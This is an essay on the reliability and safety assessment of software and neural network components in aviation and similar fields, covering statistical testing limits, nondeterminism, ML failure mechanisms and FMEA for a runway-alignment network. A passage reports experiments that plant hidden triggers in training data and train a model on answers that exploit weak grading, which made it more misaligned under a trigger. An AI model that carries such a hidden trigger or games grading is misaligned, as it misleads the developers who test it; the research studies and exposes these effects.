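If engineers could measure the failure rate of finished software, they would have less need to rely on the development process. Two 1993 papers explain why they cannot do so for the most critical software. One is by Littlewood and Strigini, and the other is *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli.

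Suppose that a program fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). If λ equals 3/t, this probability is e⁻³, or about 5%. A program with a higher rate would therefore have failed during the test at least 95% of the time. After t hours without a failure, testers can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 3/t. To support a claim of 10⁻⁹ per hour they need

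t = 3 / 10⁻⁹ = 3 × 10⁹ hours,

or about 342,000 years. An annex to IEC 61508 lists the same 3 billion hours for its highest safety level.

The next table applies this rule to the FAA's limits for the four classes of failure condition.

| Class | Rate to show, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One computer | 1,000 computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 125 days | 3 hours |
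| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,420 years | 3.4 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

The last column is optimistic. Daniels and Tudor object that running a million copies for an hour each provides no evidence about what happens in the second hour. The test inputs must also match those the software receives in service, and developers normally have to restart the test if they change the software.

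Even a large fleet's operating record is too short to demonstrate the failure rate required for a catastrophic condition. The flaw behind the Qantas flight 72 upset appeared only once in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. If it had never appeared, that record would still have supported only a rate of about 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is a hundred times too high.

A different approach to statistics gives much the same answer. Littlewood and Strigini prefer Bayesian methods, which combine test results with what an observer believed beforehand. For an observer who starts with no useful knowledge and then sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of a further t hours without one is

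t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore one half. To expect an even chance of 10⁹ hours without failure, the observer must first see 10⁹ such hours. A strong prior belief shortens the wait, but the conclusion then rests mostly on that belief. Someone who tests for 1,000 hours and concludes that the software has an even chance of lasting a million must practically have believed this before the test.

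Butler and Finelli also examined several possible shortcuts, one of which is to correct errors as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, the probability that a program would fail on a given input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as its developers removed six errors. A flight control program that receives ten inputs a second would need a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input to meet a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. If the trend continued perfectly, the developers would have to remove 23 errors, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

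Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in data from a command and control system, where almost twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold, because frequent errors show up early in testing and the rare ones remain.

Another shortcut is to run three different versions of a program and use the majority output. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs and the system runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, the probability that two of them fail together during an hour is about 10⁻⁸. If they don't, the probability could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻². To rule out joint failures, engineers would have to test the combined system for as long as they would have tested a single highly reliable program. If joint failures occurred at 10⁻⁷ per hour, a century of testing would probably reveal none.

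Testing can work for systems that receive inputs rarely, because a computer can skip the time between inputs and run through years of operation quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program with one input a day would need about 1.3 years of testing if each input took a tenth of a second to test. Flight control software has no such gaps to skip. Faster computers have since made long simulated tests more practical, but Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 2011 that engineers must then trust the simulator and whatever decides whether each answer is correct.

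A good record on earlier projects is also not enough to show that a new product meets its target. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its past uses, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, so the next product still has a one in twelve chance of missing its target, even if every past project reached 10⁻⁹, which nobody has shown.

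### Can a deterministic program have a failure rate?

The standards' division between random and systematic failures suggests that a software failure has no meaningful rate. Researchers in software reliability disagree, because a program that always fails on a certain input may still receive that input at random. Ladkin makes this argument in the chapter *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*.

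Take the reversed sign in the runway system, in the routine that runs only after a camera has failed. If each of the three cameras fails on one landing in a thousand, the routine will run, and the software will fail, on about three landings in a thousand. Butler and Finelli give the general formula. If each input has a probability p of triggering a failure and the program receives K inputs per hour, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is

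1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt).

This is the same law that engineers use for hardware with a constant failure rate, here equal to Kp.

Such a rate is specific to a program in a particular environment. The alignment software that had worked on Ariane 4 failed on Ariane 5's first flight because the trajectory was different. Engineers who knew enough about an error to calculate its rate would also correct it. To estimate the rate for unknown errors, they have to observe the software in operation, where the 3/t limit applies again.

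Defenders of DO-178C reject the idea of a software failure rate more firmly. The standard states that developing software to a certain level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". Tudor (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, told Littlewood that a program either works in its context of use or doesn't, and that an unpredictable world does not make the program random.

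Daniels and Tudor later gave the example of a program that mishandles 29 February and starts running on 1 March 2016. By the end of 28 February 2020 it has run for 35,040 hours without failing. The 3/t rule puts its failure rate below about 10⁻⁴ per hour, but the program is certain to fail the next day.

In *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (2022), Littlewood and Strigini answered that this is a textbook mistake. If a program depends on the date, its tests must sample all the dates on which people will use it. Ladkin dealt with the counterexample similarly in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (2022). Testers can treat a program's runs as independent trials only if the probability of failure is the same each time, and they can help ensure this by resetting the memory before every run.

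That is a fair answer for a program that can be reset and whose dependencies are known. A nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system comes close, because it rarely has to act and can start from the same state each time. The target for the software in the primary protection system of the British reactor Sizewell B was no more than one failure in 1,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini report that statistical testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence. By the 3/t rule, about 3,000 correct responses would give 95% confidence. The target could be this modest because the plant had other protection, including a hard-wired backup system. The leap-year example is a warning about software that runs continuously and retains data, because testers can sample only the conditions they know to matter.

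Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but too rarely for standards to require it. A developer who does only what the standard requires may therefore miss a chance to reduce risk.

Both sides accept that nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹ before an aircraft enters service. Daniels and Tudor rely instead on nearly 30 years of experience with DO-178B and its successor. In that time, they write, no airliner was destroyed in passenger service because software developed to these standards failed to implement its requirements correctly. This record is better than the one passengers experience because it excludes accidents caused by wrong requirements, such as the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. In both crashes, the software correctly implemented requirements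 that led it to push the nose down after a sensor failed.

Littlewood and Strigini add that an appeal to 30 years of service is itself a loose statistical argument. To make it properly, Daniels and Tudor would have to show that most systems achieved 10⁻⁹ and that the standard was the reason. Rushby suggests other possible reasons, including experienced companies, slow changes in design and thorough accident investigations.

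There is one proposal for connecting evidence about the development process to a probability. Rushby describes it as "possible perfection". Perfect software would never cause a safety failure, however long it ran. Reviews and proofs cannot reveal how often a flawed program will fail, but they can make it more likely that the program has no dangerous flaw at all. Since perfect software never fails,

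P(failure) = P(not perfect) × P(failure if not perfect).

If assessors are 99% sure that a program is perfect, and believe that it would otherwise fail once in 10,000 demands, the overall probability of failure per demand is 10⁻⁶. This reasoning would explain why software developed to level A, which has more objectives, should fail less often than software developed to level B. However, no standard assigns a probability of perfection to any level. Littlewood and Strigini expect that a rough estimate of what DO-178C achieves would almost certainly imply too high a probability of catastrophic failure over the life of an aircraft type, though testing and service experience could then reduce that probability.

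## What is different about the faults of a learned component?

A neural network is a fixed calculation once training has ended, so if it gives a wrong answer for an image, it will normally give the same wrong answer every time it receives that image. The first claim in the definition of a systematic failure, that the same conditions reproduce it, therefore mostly holds. The second claim, that the failure has a specific cause, is less certain, because engineers may find no weight, training example or requirement that is wrong by itself.

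### Does a frozen network repeat its failures?

The NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) calls a network "static" if its structure and parameters don't change in service. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) points out that a static model is deterministic, so its right and wrong answers are both systematic.

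Chance enters mainly during training, which usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. Delseny and colleagues can therefore call learning algorithms "fundamentally stochastic" even though a frozen network gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) cites a case in which the same training run, repeated on different platforms, gave accuracies that differed by 2.9%. Engineers who train a network twice may thus get two different networks.

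Pai's description applies to a network as a mathematical function. A real computer rounds its numbers, so the result of a sum depends on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 has the same result. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A network adds up many products, and its software sets the order to suit the processor and the number of inputs handled together.

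The effect can be large in language models because they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and one changed token can alter everything after it. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four models under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, with the most probable token always chosen. One model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across these combinations in a common 16-bit number format, but did not vary with 32-bit numbers.

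Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of addition to the way a processor schedules parallel work. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI developer Thinking Machines, instead attributes it to the batch size, which changes with the number of other people using the server. The company's researchers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got identical results, but when they gave a large model the same request 1,000 times, they got 80 different answers. After they made the order of addition independent of the batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same, but a test workload took 42 seconds instead of 26.

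Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, also traced changes in output to batching. They reran 32,640 steps of a small language model under identical conditions, and no token changed. In batches of 32, 62 tokens changed (0.19%), all at steps where the two leading candidates had almost equal scores. The rounding differences also depended on input length. At 512 tokens there were none for any batch size tested, but at 384 tokens they appeared for batches of 8 and 16, so a test at a single length could wrongly suggest that a system always gives the same output for the same input.

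The runway system's perception units would run a much smaller network, probably on an embedded processor, and the evidence for such networks is more reassuring. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra, 2026) reports tests of a small image classifier on four Raspberry Pi computers with three processor designs. For all 1,000 test images, the outputs were identical across the computers to the last bit. Changing only the software library that does the arithmetic, on the same computer, changed every output slightly but did not change any image's label. Converting the network to 8-bit integers removed even these differences, because adding integers involves no rounding.

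In a preliminary run, their software accepted a request for one library but used another without warning. An investigator who trusted the settings could use the wrong arithmetic when trying to reproduce a failure.

Some systems are also random by design. Language models often choose each token at random, favouring the more probable ones, and repeating a failure then requires the same random numbers as well as the same input. In the other exceptions, as with the 16-bit counter that Daniels and Tudor imagined, the output depends on something the tester did not record.

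### Why a wrong output may have no single cause

The reversed sign in the runway software is in one line, and comparing that line with the requirement shows that it is wrong. If the network instead reports two metres left when the aeroplane is two metres right, most of its parameters contributed to that output. An engineer could correct the output by adjusting any of many different weights, so a successful adjustment would not show which weight was at fault. The adjustment would also change the outputs for other images.

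The fault is no easier to trace to particular training examples. Each image changed the weights slightly, and every image may be labelled with the correct distance.

Requirements help less than they do for ordinary software. AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020), the report of a project by aircraft makers, their suppliers, NASA and the FAA, explains that data sets take over much of the role of requirements. Engineers also find it hard to tell which part of a network performs which function. A requirement can state how accurate the runway network's estimate must be, but it cannot list the grey values that mean "two metres left"; engineers train a network because they cannot write such a list.

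The tests that expose unintended code at level A don't help much either, because the code that evaluates a network consists mostly of loops of multiplications and additions, and processing a single image runs nearly all of it. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) concludes that the output of a learned component can be wrong even if its developers followed a reliable process throughout.

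Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, show where such wrong outputs come from. Take a network N that sorts inputs into classes. Let f(x) be the right answer for an input x, and p(x) the probability of meeting that input in service. The probability of a wrong answer is

G(N) = Σ p(x) over all x for which N(x) ≠ f(x).

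Now let G₁ be the lowest value that any network with the same architecture could reach, and G₀ the lowest that any method at all could reach. Then

G(N) = [G(N) − G₁] + [G₁ − G₀] + G₀.

The first term is the estimation error, which arises because training did not find the best weights. The second is the approximation error, which arises because the architecture cannot represent a better solution. The third is the Bayes error, which remains because the input does not fully determine the answer. For example, if two positions of an aeroplane produce the same 128 grey values, no network can estimate both correctly.

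Suppose a network is wrong 5% of the time, the best network of its kind 3% and the best possible method 1%. The three terms are then 2%, 2% and 1%. Delseny and colleagues divide the first term further, into the error from training on only a sample of the possible inputs and the error from stopping the search before it reaches the best weights.

These are errors in the machine-learning sense, and all of them can occur without anyone making a mistake. In practice nobody knows G₁ or G₀, so engineers cannot use the formula to tell which term explains a particular wrong answer. Bensalem and colleagues also doubt that a perfect model exists for any real application, because researchers find failures so easily. If they are right, Rushby's argument from possible perfection gives almost no support to a learned component, since the probability that it is imperfect is close to one.

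Learned components can still fail for ordinary reasons. If someone mislabels a thousand images, or a routine mirrors each image before the network receives it, investigators can find and correct the mistake.

### What makes a failure emergent?

Even an ordinary software error needs a trigger, so a failure isn't emergent just because several factors were necessary. The reversed sign is an ordinary error because it violates a requirement and, once the trigger occurs, produces the wrong output by itself. This suggests an exact definition for failures inside a model. A wrong output for an input within the operating domain is emergent if no built-in factor (data, training procedure or architecture) both violates its requirements and is enough to produce that output when the other factors are acceptable.

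At the system level, a failure is emergent if every component meets its specification but the system does not meet its requirements. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study of past disasters and their lessons for AI, stresses that accidents can happen this way. It calls safety an emergent property because safety is simplest to describe for the whole system and needlessly complicated to describe part by part.

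Suppose the runway network's specification limits its average error over many landings, and the steering software relies on errors in successive images cancelling out. One evening a long shadow shifts every estimate several metres in the same direction. The network's average error stays within its limit and the steering software meets its specification, but the aeroplane leaves the runway. The component specifications together do not imply the system requirement.

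Neither definition depends on whether anyone expected the failure. The overflow on Ariane 5 surprised its developers but came from identifiable errors. The makers of the runway network can expect it to give wrong outputs for some night images without being able to name a defect.

People sometimes call a failure emergent when they mean only that nobody foresaw it. Kroll and colleagues warn that someone often did foresee it. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that the rubber seals could fail in the cold.

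They also discuss a model that American health providers used to select patients for extra care. It estimated medical need from each patient's treatment costs. Black patients spend less on care than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but missed this effect. The failure was unforeseen but not emergent under the definition above, because using cost to measure need was a mistake in the requirements and was enough to cause it.

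### Mechanisms of failure in trained models

Training data can leave out conditions that the component later meets. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) describes such shifts between training and operation as a frequent trigger of failures. One example is the runway network trained only on afternoon images, which was far less accurate at night. If the requirements include night landings, the lack of night images is an error in the data. If they don't, the mistake is using the network at night, much as Ariane 5 used software meant for Ariane 4.

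The network trained in all four kinds of light is a harder case, because it did worse at night even though its training data included night images. The test results do not show whether more night images, a larger network or sharper pictures would help.

A network can also react strongly to small changes in its input. Take one artificial neuron that multiplies 128 grey values by weights of 0.1 or −0.1 and adds the results. If every grey value shifts by 0.01 in the least favourable direction, the sum moves by

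128 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.128.

Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, and typically move the sum by only about √128 × 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.011. A deliberate search is therefore much more likely than ordinary noise to produce a harmful change.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, searched for tiny changes to medical images that left a model's answer right on a single graphics processor but made it wrong on several linked ones. They found such changes for 21% to 43% of inputs with conventional image models, and for 32% to 98% with models that combine images and text. In one test, a model labelled an abdominal CT scan correctly on a single processor but labelled the same image a chest X-ray on two linked processors.

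These percentages come from a search for the worst changes, so they are not failure rates to expect in a hospital. But the experiment shows that rounding differences can decide the answer when an image lies close to the boundary between two labels. The image, the weights and both computers may all be within their specifications when this happens.

A third mechanism is reliance on accidental cues, which are features that merely accompany the right answer in the training data. Suppose two features, s and c, always occur together in the examples, and the output should be 1 when they are present. A model that computes w₁s + w₂c fits the data whenever

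w₁ + w₂ = 1.

The model can rely on s alone (w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0), on c alone (w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1) or on any mixture. All these models are equally accurate on the training data and on test data from the same source, but they disagree on inputs that contain only one of the features.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, planted a cue of this kind in a small network that reads handwritten digits. Some training images of the digits 0 to 4 had a white patch in one corner and the wrong label, 7. The network could associate that label with the shapes of the digits or with the patch. At first it relied mainly on the shapes. When the researchers put the patch on other digits, it read only 9.8% of them as 7.

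They then added correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch and trained the network on everything together, and the figure rose to 60.5%. In the formula, the new images force w₁, the weight for the shapes, to zero, which leaves w₂ = 1 for the patch. Because the researchers planted the patch, the experiment cannot show how often networks pick up accidental cues from ordinary data.

Models that do equally well in tests can therefore behave differently in use. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues trained a small language model on a mixture of ordinary answers under a normal instruction and answers that exploited weak grading rules under an instruction only to pass the grading. After training, 4.5% of the model's answers to general questions under the normal instruction were misaligned, meaning harmful or contrary to its developers' intentions, about the same as before. Under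 the special instruction, the rate rose from 4.3% to 15.7%. Under a similar instruction that was not in the training examples, it rose from 5.0% to 9.5%. A developer who tested only the normal instruction would have found the model almost equivalent before and after training.

### A latent error that clean data makes active

The experiment with digits also shows how an error can lie hidden in training data. The mislabelled images alone had little effect on how the network read other digits. Adding correct images, which most developers would consider harmless or even helpful, made the error active. The amount of data does not explain the result, because adding the same number of correct images of the other digits lowered the figure to 6.2%. The mislabelled and correct images also had to be in the same training run, so the error did not come from later training activating something the network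 had already learned.

A careful reviewer could have spotted the wrong labels. In two other experiments by Clarke and colleagues, there was no wrong label to find.

In one experiment, a language model instructed to answer only in German wrote lists of numbers. The lists contained no German, and every request for them included the same name. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. After the researchers mixed in ordinary lists whose requests included another name or none, the trained copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that contained the original name and to none of the others.

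The other used real bird names from an 1838 book. Some are now obsolete, and one name again marked the requests for these. When the training data contained only the obsolete names, 8.1% of the model's answers to marked prompts sounded as if they came from the nineteenth century. Adding current bird names raised this to 71.9%.

Checking each set of data separately would not have revealed these effects, even if the developers had trained a trial model on each. The error arises only when the model is trained on both sets together, and it then stays latent until the cue appears in service, so a test without the cue would not reveal it either.

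The evidence comes from two small language models and a digit classifier, all trained on data that the researchers constructed. One of the language models learned the hidden behaviour without clean data when the suspect set was large enough. Nobody has shown that the effect has occurred by accident in a working product. Clarke and colleagues suggest that it could happen when developers train one model on the outputs of several specialised models, one of which has an unwanted trait.

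### Are these ordinary systematic failures?

There is a good case that the faults of a learned component don't need a new category. The output of a frozen network follows from its weights and its input, and the weights follow from the data and the training. Every failure therefore has a cause, and only a change to the data, the training or the design will eliminate it, so it meets the IEC 61508 definition of a systematic failure. This is true even if engineers don't know the cause. Investigators never found out why the unit on Qantas flight 72 began to produce spikes, but nobody concluded that it had failed in a new way.

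Pai comes close to this position without arguing for it outright. He treats a static model's wrong answers as systematic and derives a probability of failure from the chance that the model receives the inputs that cause them, much as Ladkin does for ordinary software. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) describes the harms from machine learning as both "systematic and emergent", so the two terms need not exclude each other.

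This view seems right for classification, at least for frozen networks that do not choose their outputs at random. It is less useful to an investigator, because the standards rely on causes that engineers can find and correct. In the experiment with number lists, the researchers could prevent the German answers by leaving out any one of three things: the first set of lists, the second set or the name. None of these was a mistake that an ordinary check of the data would have caught. A complete account of the cause would have to include all three, and an engineer could not tell from it which one to change.

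Kroll and colleagues hold that accidents in conventional systems often have no single root cause either. But investigators of conventional software can usually find a faulty line of code or a faulty requirement among the contributing factors, as they did after Qantas flight 72 and Ariane 5. With a learned component, they may understand how the factors combined and still find nothing that violated a requirement.

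## Can FMEA and fault trees cover a learned component?

An FMEA starts from a list of the ways a part can fail, and a fault tree ends in basic events that need no further explanation, such as a broken wire. Neither the failure list nor the basic events are obvious for a neural network. *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*, a case study of a camera-based brake, reports that machine learning in aviation remains difficult to assess for safety. The runway alignment study by Paul and colleagues, which the FAA published in July 2026 as research rather than agency policy, gives enough detail to try both methods.

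### The runway system and its failure conditions

The researchers picked runway alignment from four candidate applications, partly because a suitable network already existed. They imagine such a system could help land an aeroplane whose pilots are incapacitated, as they were on Helios Airways flight 522 in 2005. A human can override the autopilot in only one of the system's two versions.

The cameras sit on the nose, the left wing and the right wing. Each camera crops and shrinks its image and passes the result to its own perception unit, where an input filter rejects anything unlike the training data. The flight management system combines the three units' estimates of distance and heading with information from other sensors and sends steering commands to the autopilot.

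Paul and colleagues list failure conditions at three levels. At each level the system can give no output or a wrong one:

| Level | No output | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Loss of lateral steering | Incorrect lateral steering |
| Three perception units combined | No correction data from any unit | Misleading correction data |
| Network | Out-of-distribution: the filter rejects the image, so the network gives no estimate | Robustness failure: the network gives a wrong estimate |

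They attribute a robustness failure to common noise or distortion that the training data lacked, such as a slightly tilted or stretched image. An out-of-distribution input comes from a change in the data over time, such as after someone recalibrates a camera or replaces a processor. They class all six conditions as catastrophic and say the list is not exhaustive.

### A fault tree for incorrect steering

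The study contains tables but no fault tree, although its failure conditions can be arranged as one. This takes one assumption, because the study does not specify how the flight management system chooses between conflicting estimates. Suppose that it follows any two units that agree. The tree for incorrect steering then looks like this:

- Incorrect lateral steering occurs if any one of these happens (OR gate):
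  - The autopilot carries out correct commands wrongly.
  - The flight management system works out wrong commands from good estimates.
  - At least two perception units send wrong estimates that agree with each other.
- A perception unit sends a wrong estimate if any one of these happens (OR gate):
  - Its camera freezes, and the network correctly reads an outdated image.
  - Its hardware or its ordinary software fails.
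  - The network gives a wrong estimate for an image that the filter has accepted (robustness failure).

In this tree, no single perception unit can steer the aeroplane off the runway, because the other two outvote it. The minimal cut sets for these units are the three possible pairs.

Under the study's requirements, the flight management system must also raise a failure alarm when the estimates from all three units disagree for ten cycles in a row. Suppose the aeroplane is exactly on the centre line. If the units report 0 metres, 3 metres right and 4 metres left for ten cycles, the alarm goes off. If they report 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1 metres left, they agree, so there is no alarm and the aeroplane steers 4 metres to the right.

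The study does not give the length of a cycle. If a cycle lasted one second, the interval between the training images, the aeroplane would roll for ten seconds before the alarm. In the version without human supervision, the alarm would help only if other equipment could take over the steering.

The tree for loss of steering has an AND gate, because steering is lost only if all three units stop sending data. A unit stops if its camera or computer fails, or if its filter rejects the image, so the filter affects both trees. A stricter filter rejects more images that the network would have misread, but also more that the network would have read correctly. This makes wrong steering less likely and loss of steering more likely, and both are catastrophic. Paul and colleagues leave open how to define an abnormal image.

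### Where the tree stops explaining

If an entry reads "the camera freezes", engineers can find out why it happens, count how often and buy a better camera. "Robustness failure" describes a kind of wrong output without indicating what in the data, the training or the network produced it, so an engineer who reaches this entry doesn't know what to change. "Out-of-distribution" describes a kind of input and is more useful, because the study's examples, such as a recalibrated camera, are causes that maintenance rules could control.

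The test results show how much this matters. The makers trained one network on all four kinds of light and one on each kind alone. The table gives each network's squared error, summed over distance and heading.

| Training images | Morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning only | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon only | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast only | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
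| Night only | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The morning-only network fits the fault tree well. Its error rises from 2.3 on morning images to 103.4 at night. If the outputs are in metres and degrees, and distance accounts for the whole error, the typical error rises from about 1.5 metres to about 10. Night images are out of distribution for this network, so a working filter would reject them and the unit would send no estimate.

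The study adopts the network trained on all four kinds of light, but the fault tree has no entry for that network's night error, the largest weakness in the test results. The error is 15.7, or about 4 metres by the same calculation. A quarter of the training images were night images, so there is no reason to expect the filter to reject them. They are also not distorted versions of familiar images, so "robustness failure" as the study describes it does not cover them.

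An analyst could add "poor performance at night" as a basic event, but this would only record the test result. The table is evidence against the explanation that daytime images crowded out night images during training, because the network trained only on night images had an even higher error at night.

Paul and colleagues deal with unexplained wrong outputs by defining any network behaviour that can lead to a higher-level failure condition as a failure condition itself. The analysis therefore covers every dangerous output, but the lowest level of the tree partly repeats the level above it.

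To address robustness failures, the researchers require the training data to include altered copies of images that cover all known variations that could affect the output, except deliberate attacks. This requirement is limited because it covers only known variations, and their study does not assess its quality.

The researchers then base their safety argument on a list of failure conditions. Nobody can pick out the parts of a network that no requirement calls for, so they instead require developers to identify every failure condition of the component and mitigate it, either in the component or in the equipment that receives its output. The argument is sound if the list is complete, but they acknowledge that completeness is hard to prove for a real-world system.

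### What a shared blind spot does to three units

A blind spot is a set of inputs that a network misreads. If all three units have the same blind spot, a single image condition can make them all fail at once. The pairs in the fault tree then no longer matter, because the condition is a minimal cut set by itself.

The three cameras protect against problems that affect only one of them, such as dirt on a lens or a loose mounting. But all three look at the same runway at the same moment, so darkness, a wet surface or a long shadow affects every camera. A weakness in the networks for that condition would make several estimates wrong at once, and two wrong estimates that are close together, even if not identical, are enough to defeat the alarm.

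All the training images came from a camera on the right wing, and the study does not explain how engineers would obtain networks for the nose and the left wing, so it is unclear how similar the three networks would be. Engineers could mirror the images from the left wing and reuse the right-wing network, but the reused network would have the same blind spots. They could also train a separate network for each camera position, but if the training images came from the same simulated runway, none of the networks would be trained on anything the simulator left out.

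The FAA would count the networks' failures as a single failure unless there was evidence that the networks fail on different images. The three-way redundancy would then break the rule against single failures with catastrophic effects, however accurate each network was. Paul and colleagues call their use of redundancy a simple notional example and do not claim to have shown that the networks fail independently.

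This design goes directly against the *Machine learning handbook* (2024) from ECSS, the body through which the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry write common standards. The handbook recommends that one learned component should not compensate for another ("Do not mitigate ML with more ML").

The handbook excludes category A, the most critical class of software. Software belongs to that class if its failure could be catastrophic and nothing else can compensate for the failure. Any software that compensates for such a failure must itself be in category A, so ECSS gives no guidance for using a second network as the safeguard for the first.

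The handbook instead recommends a "safety cage", a set of simple rules and conventional programs around the network. Its example is a lunar lander that uses a network to estimate its distance from the surface while a conventional algorithm makes a coarser estimate. If the two differ too much, the cage checks whether the current input resembles the network's training data and selects which estimate to use.

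On the runway, this would mean checking the cameras against something independent of them, such as satellite navigation. Comparing images only with the training data would not help at night, because night images resemble that data and the network still reads them badly. A cage can also add dangers. ECSS warns that a system may pass through other unsafe states while switching to the backup.

### Failure modes in the space handbook

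ECSS also lists failure modes for an FMEA of a learned component, covering the component's function and its input and output data. The runway system examples in the table are illustrative.

| Failure mode | Example in a perception unit |
|---|---|
| Function not performed | The unit sends no estimate |
| Function performed wrongly | The estimate is 4 metres too far left |
| Function performed at the wrong time | The estimate is right but arrives after the aeroplane has moved on |
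| Too much input | Two images arrive where the unit expects one |
| Too little input | Part of the image is missing |
| Incorrect value | The camera's pre-processing supplies wrong grey values |
| Value out of range | A grey value is 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Wrong type | The camera sends whole numbers where the network expects fractions |

The list is a good check on the connections between a network and its surroundings, where ordinary mistakes are common and easy to correct. The Ariane 5 overflow would have belonged on it. But seven of the eight entries have little to do with learning, and every wrong answer resulting from training falls under "function performed wrongly". The cells for causes and effects in the handbook's sample table are empty.

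This follows from ECSS's view that engineers can prepare the analysis without knowing how the function will work inside, which lets them start early. The handbook treats the model as the smallest unit of software and assumes that the training phase raises no safety questions. Its lunar example is hard to reconcile with that assumption. If the network overestimates the distance, the lander fires its engines too late and crashes. The handbook lists input values under-represented in the training data among the likely causes.

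*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning (2022)* shows how to fill in the missing causes. Its table for a pedestrian detector connects each class of error to an insufficiency in the model, then to an underlying cause, and finally to countermeasures and ways of measuring them. It recommends working both forwards from possible causes and backwards from failures found in tests.

The same work describes safety assurance as a search for the best balance between properties that may conflict. In the runway results, for example, training on all four kinds of light gave the lowest error at night, but the error on overcast images was 2.7, more than twice that of the network trained only on those images. An engineer who fixes one failure mode in an FMEA may therefore have to reassess another.

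### FMEA of the training process

Manufacturers also use process FMEA, in which they list the steps of production instead of the parts of the product, and consider how each step could go wrong and how that would affect the result. In *Introducing The ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025) apply this method to developing a learned component. Most of them work for Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks.

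The paper divides the work into eleven steps. Developers request, collect, ingest, validate and preprocess data, then train, tune and analyse the model, and finally deploy it, validate it and study feedback from its use. The paper lists 37 potential failures across these steps, each with a countermeasure. For example, slow data collection can leave a model trained on data from the wrong season, and a test set derived from the training data can give false confidence.

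As in other FMEAs, a team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs and for how hard it is to detect. The product of the three scores is the risk priority number, and the team deals with the failures with the highest numbers first. Schmitt and colleagues supply a template with failure modes, causes and countermeasures already filled in. Guide words such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too little" help the team think of other failure modes.

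The following row uses the runway network's night error as an example. Each of the network's 128 grey values is the average of the 16 brightest pixels in a 16 by 16 block. This averaging may work badly in the dark, when runway lights could outshine the painted centre line. The study does not investigate this, so the cause in the row is a hypothesis, and the scores are invented.

| Column | Entry |
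|---|---|
| Step | Preprocess data |
| Guide word | Too little |
| Failure mode | Insufficient preprocessing: the 128 numbers do not show clearly where the centre line is |
| Cause | Only the brightest pixels count, and at night these may belong to lights |
| Effect on the component | Wrong distance and heading at night |
| Effect on the aeroplane | Incorrect steering after touchdown |
| Severity | 10 |
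| Current control | Separate tests for each kind of light |
| Occurrence | 5 |
| Detection | 3, because the separate tests reveal the high error |
| Risk priority number | 10 × 5 × 3 = 150 |
| Recommended action | Retrain with a finer grid and repeat the night test |
| Owner | The team responsible for camera pre-processing |

The row is more useful to an engineer than "robustness failure" because it gives a possible cause that the team can test with a finer grid. If the night error then falls well below 15.7, the loss of detail was at least part of the cause. If it doesn't, the team can rule out this explanation and try another.

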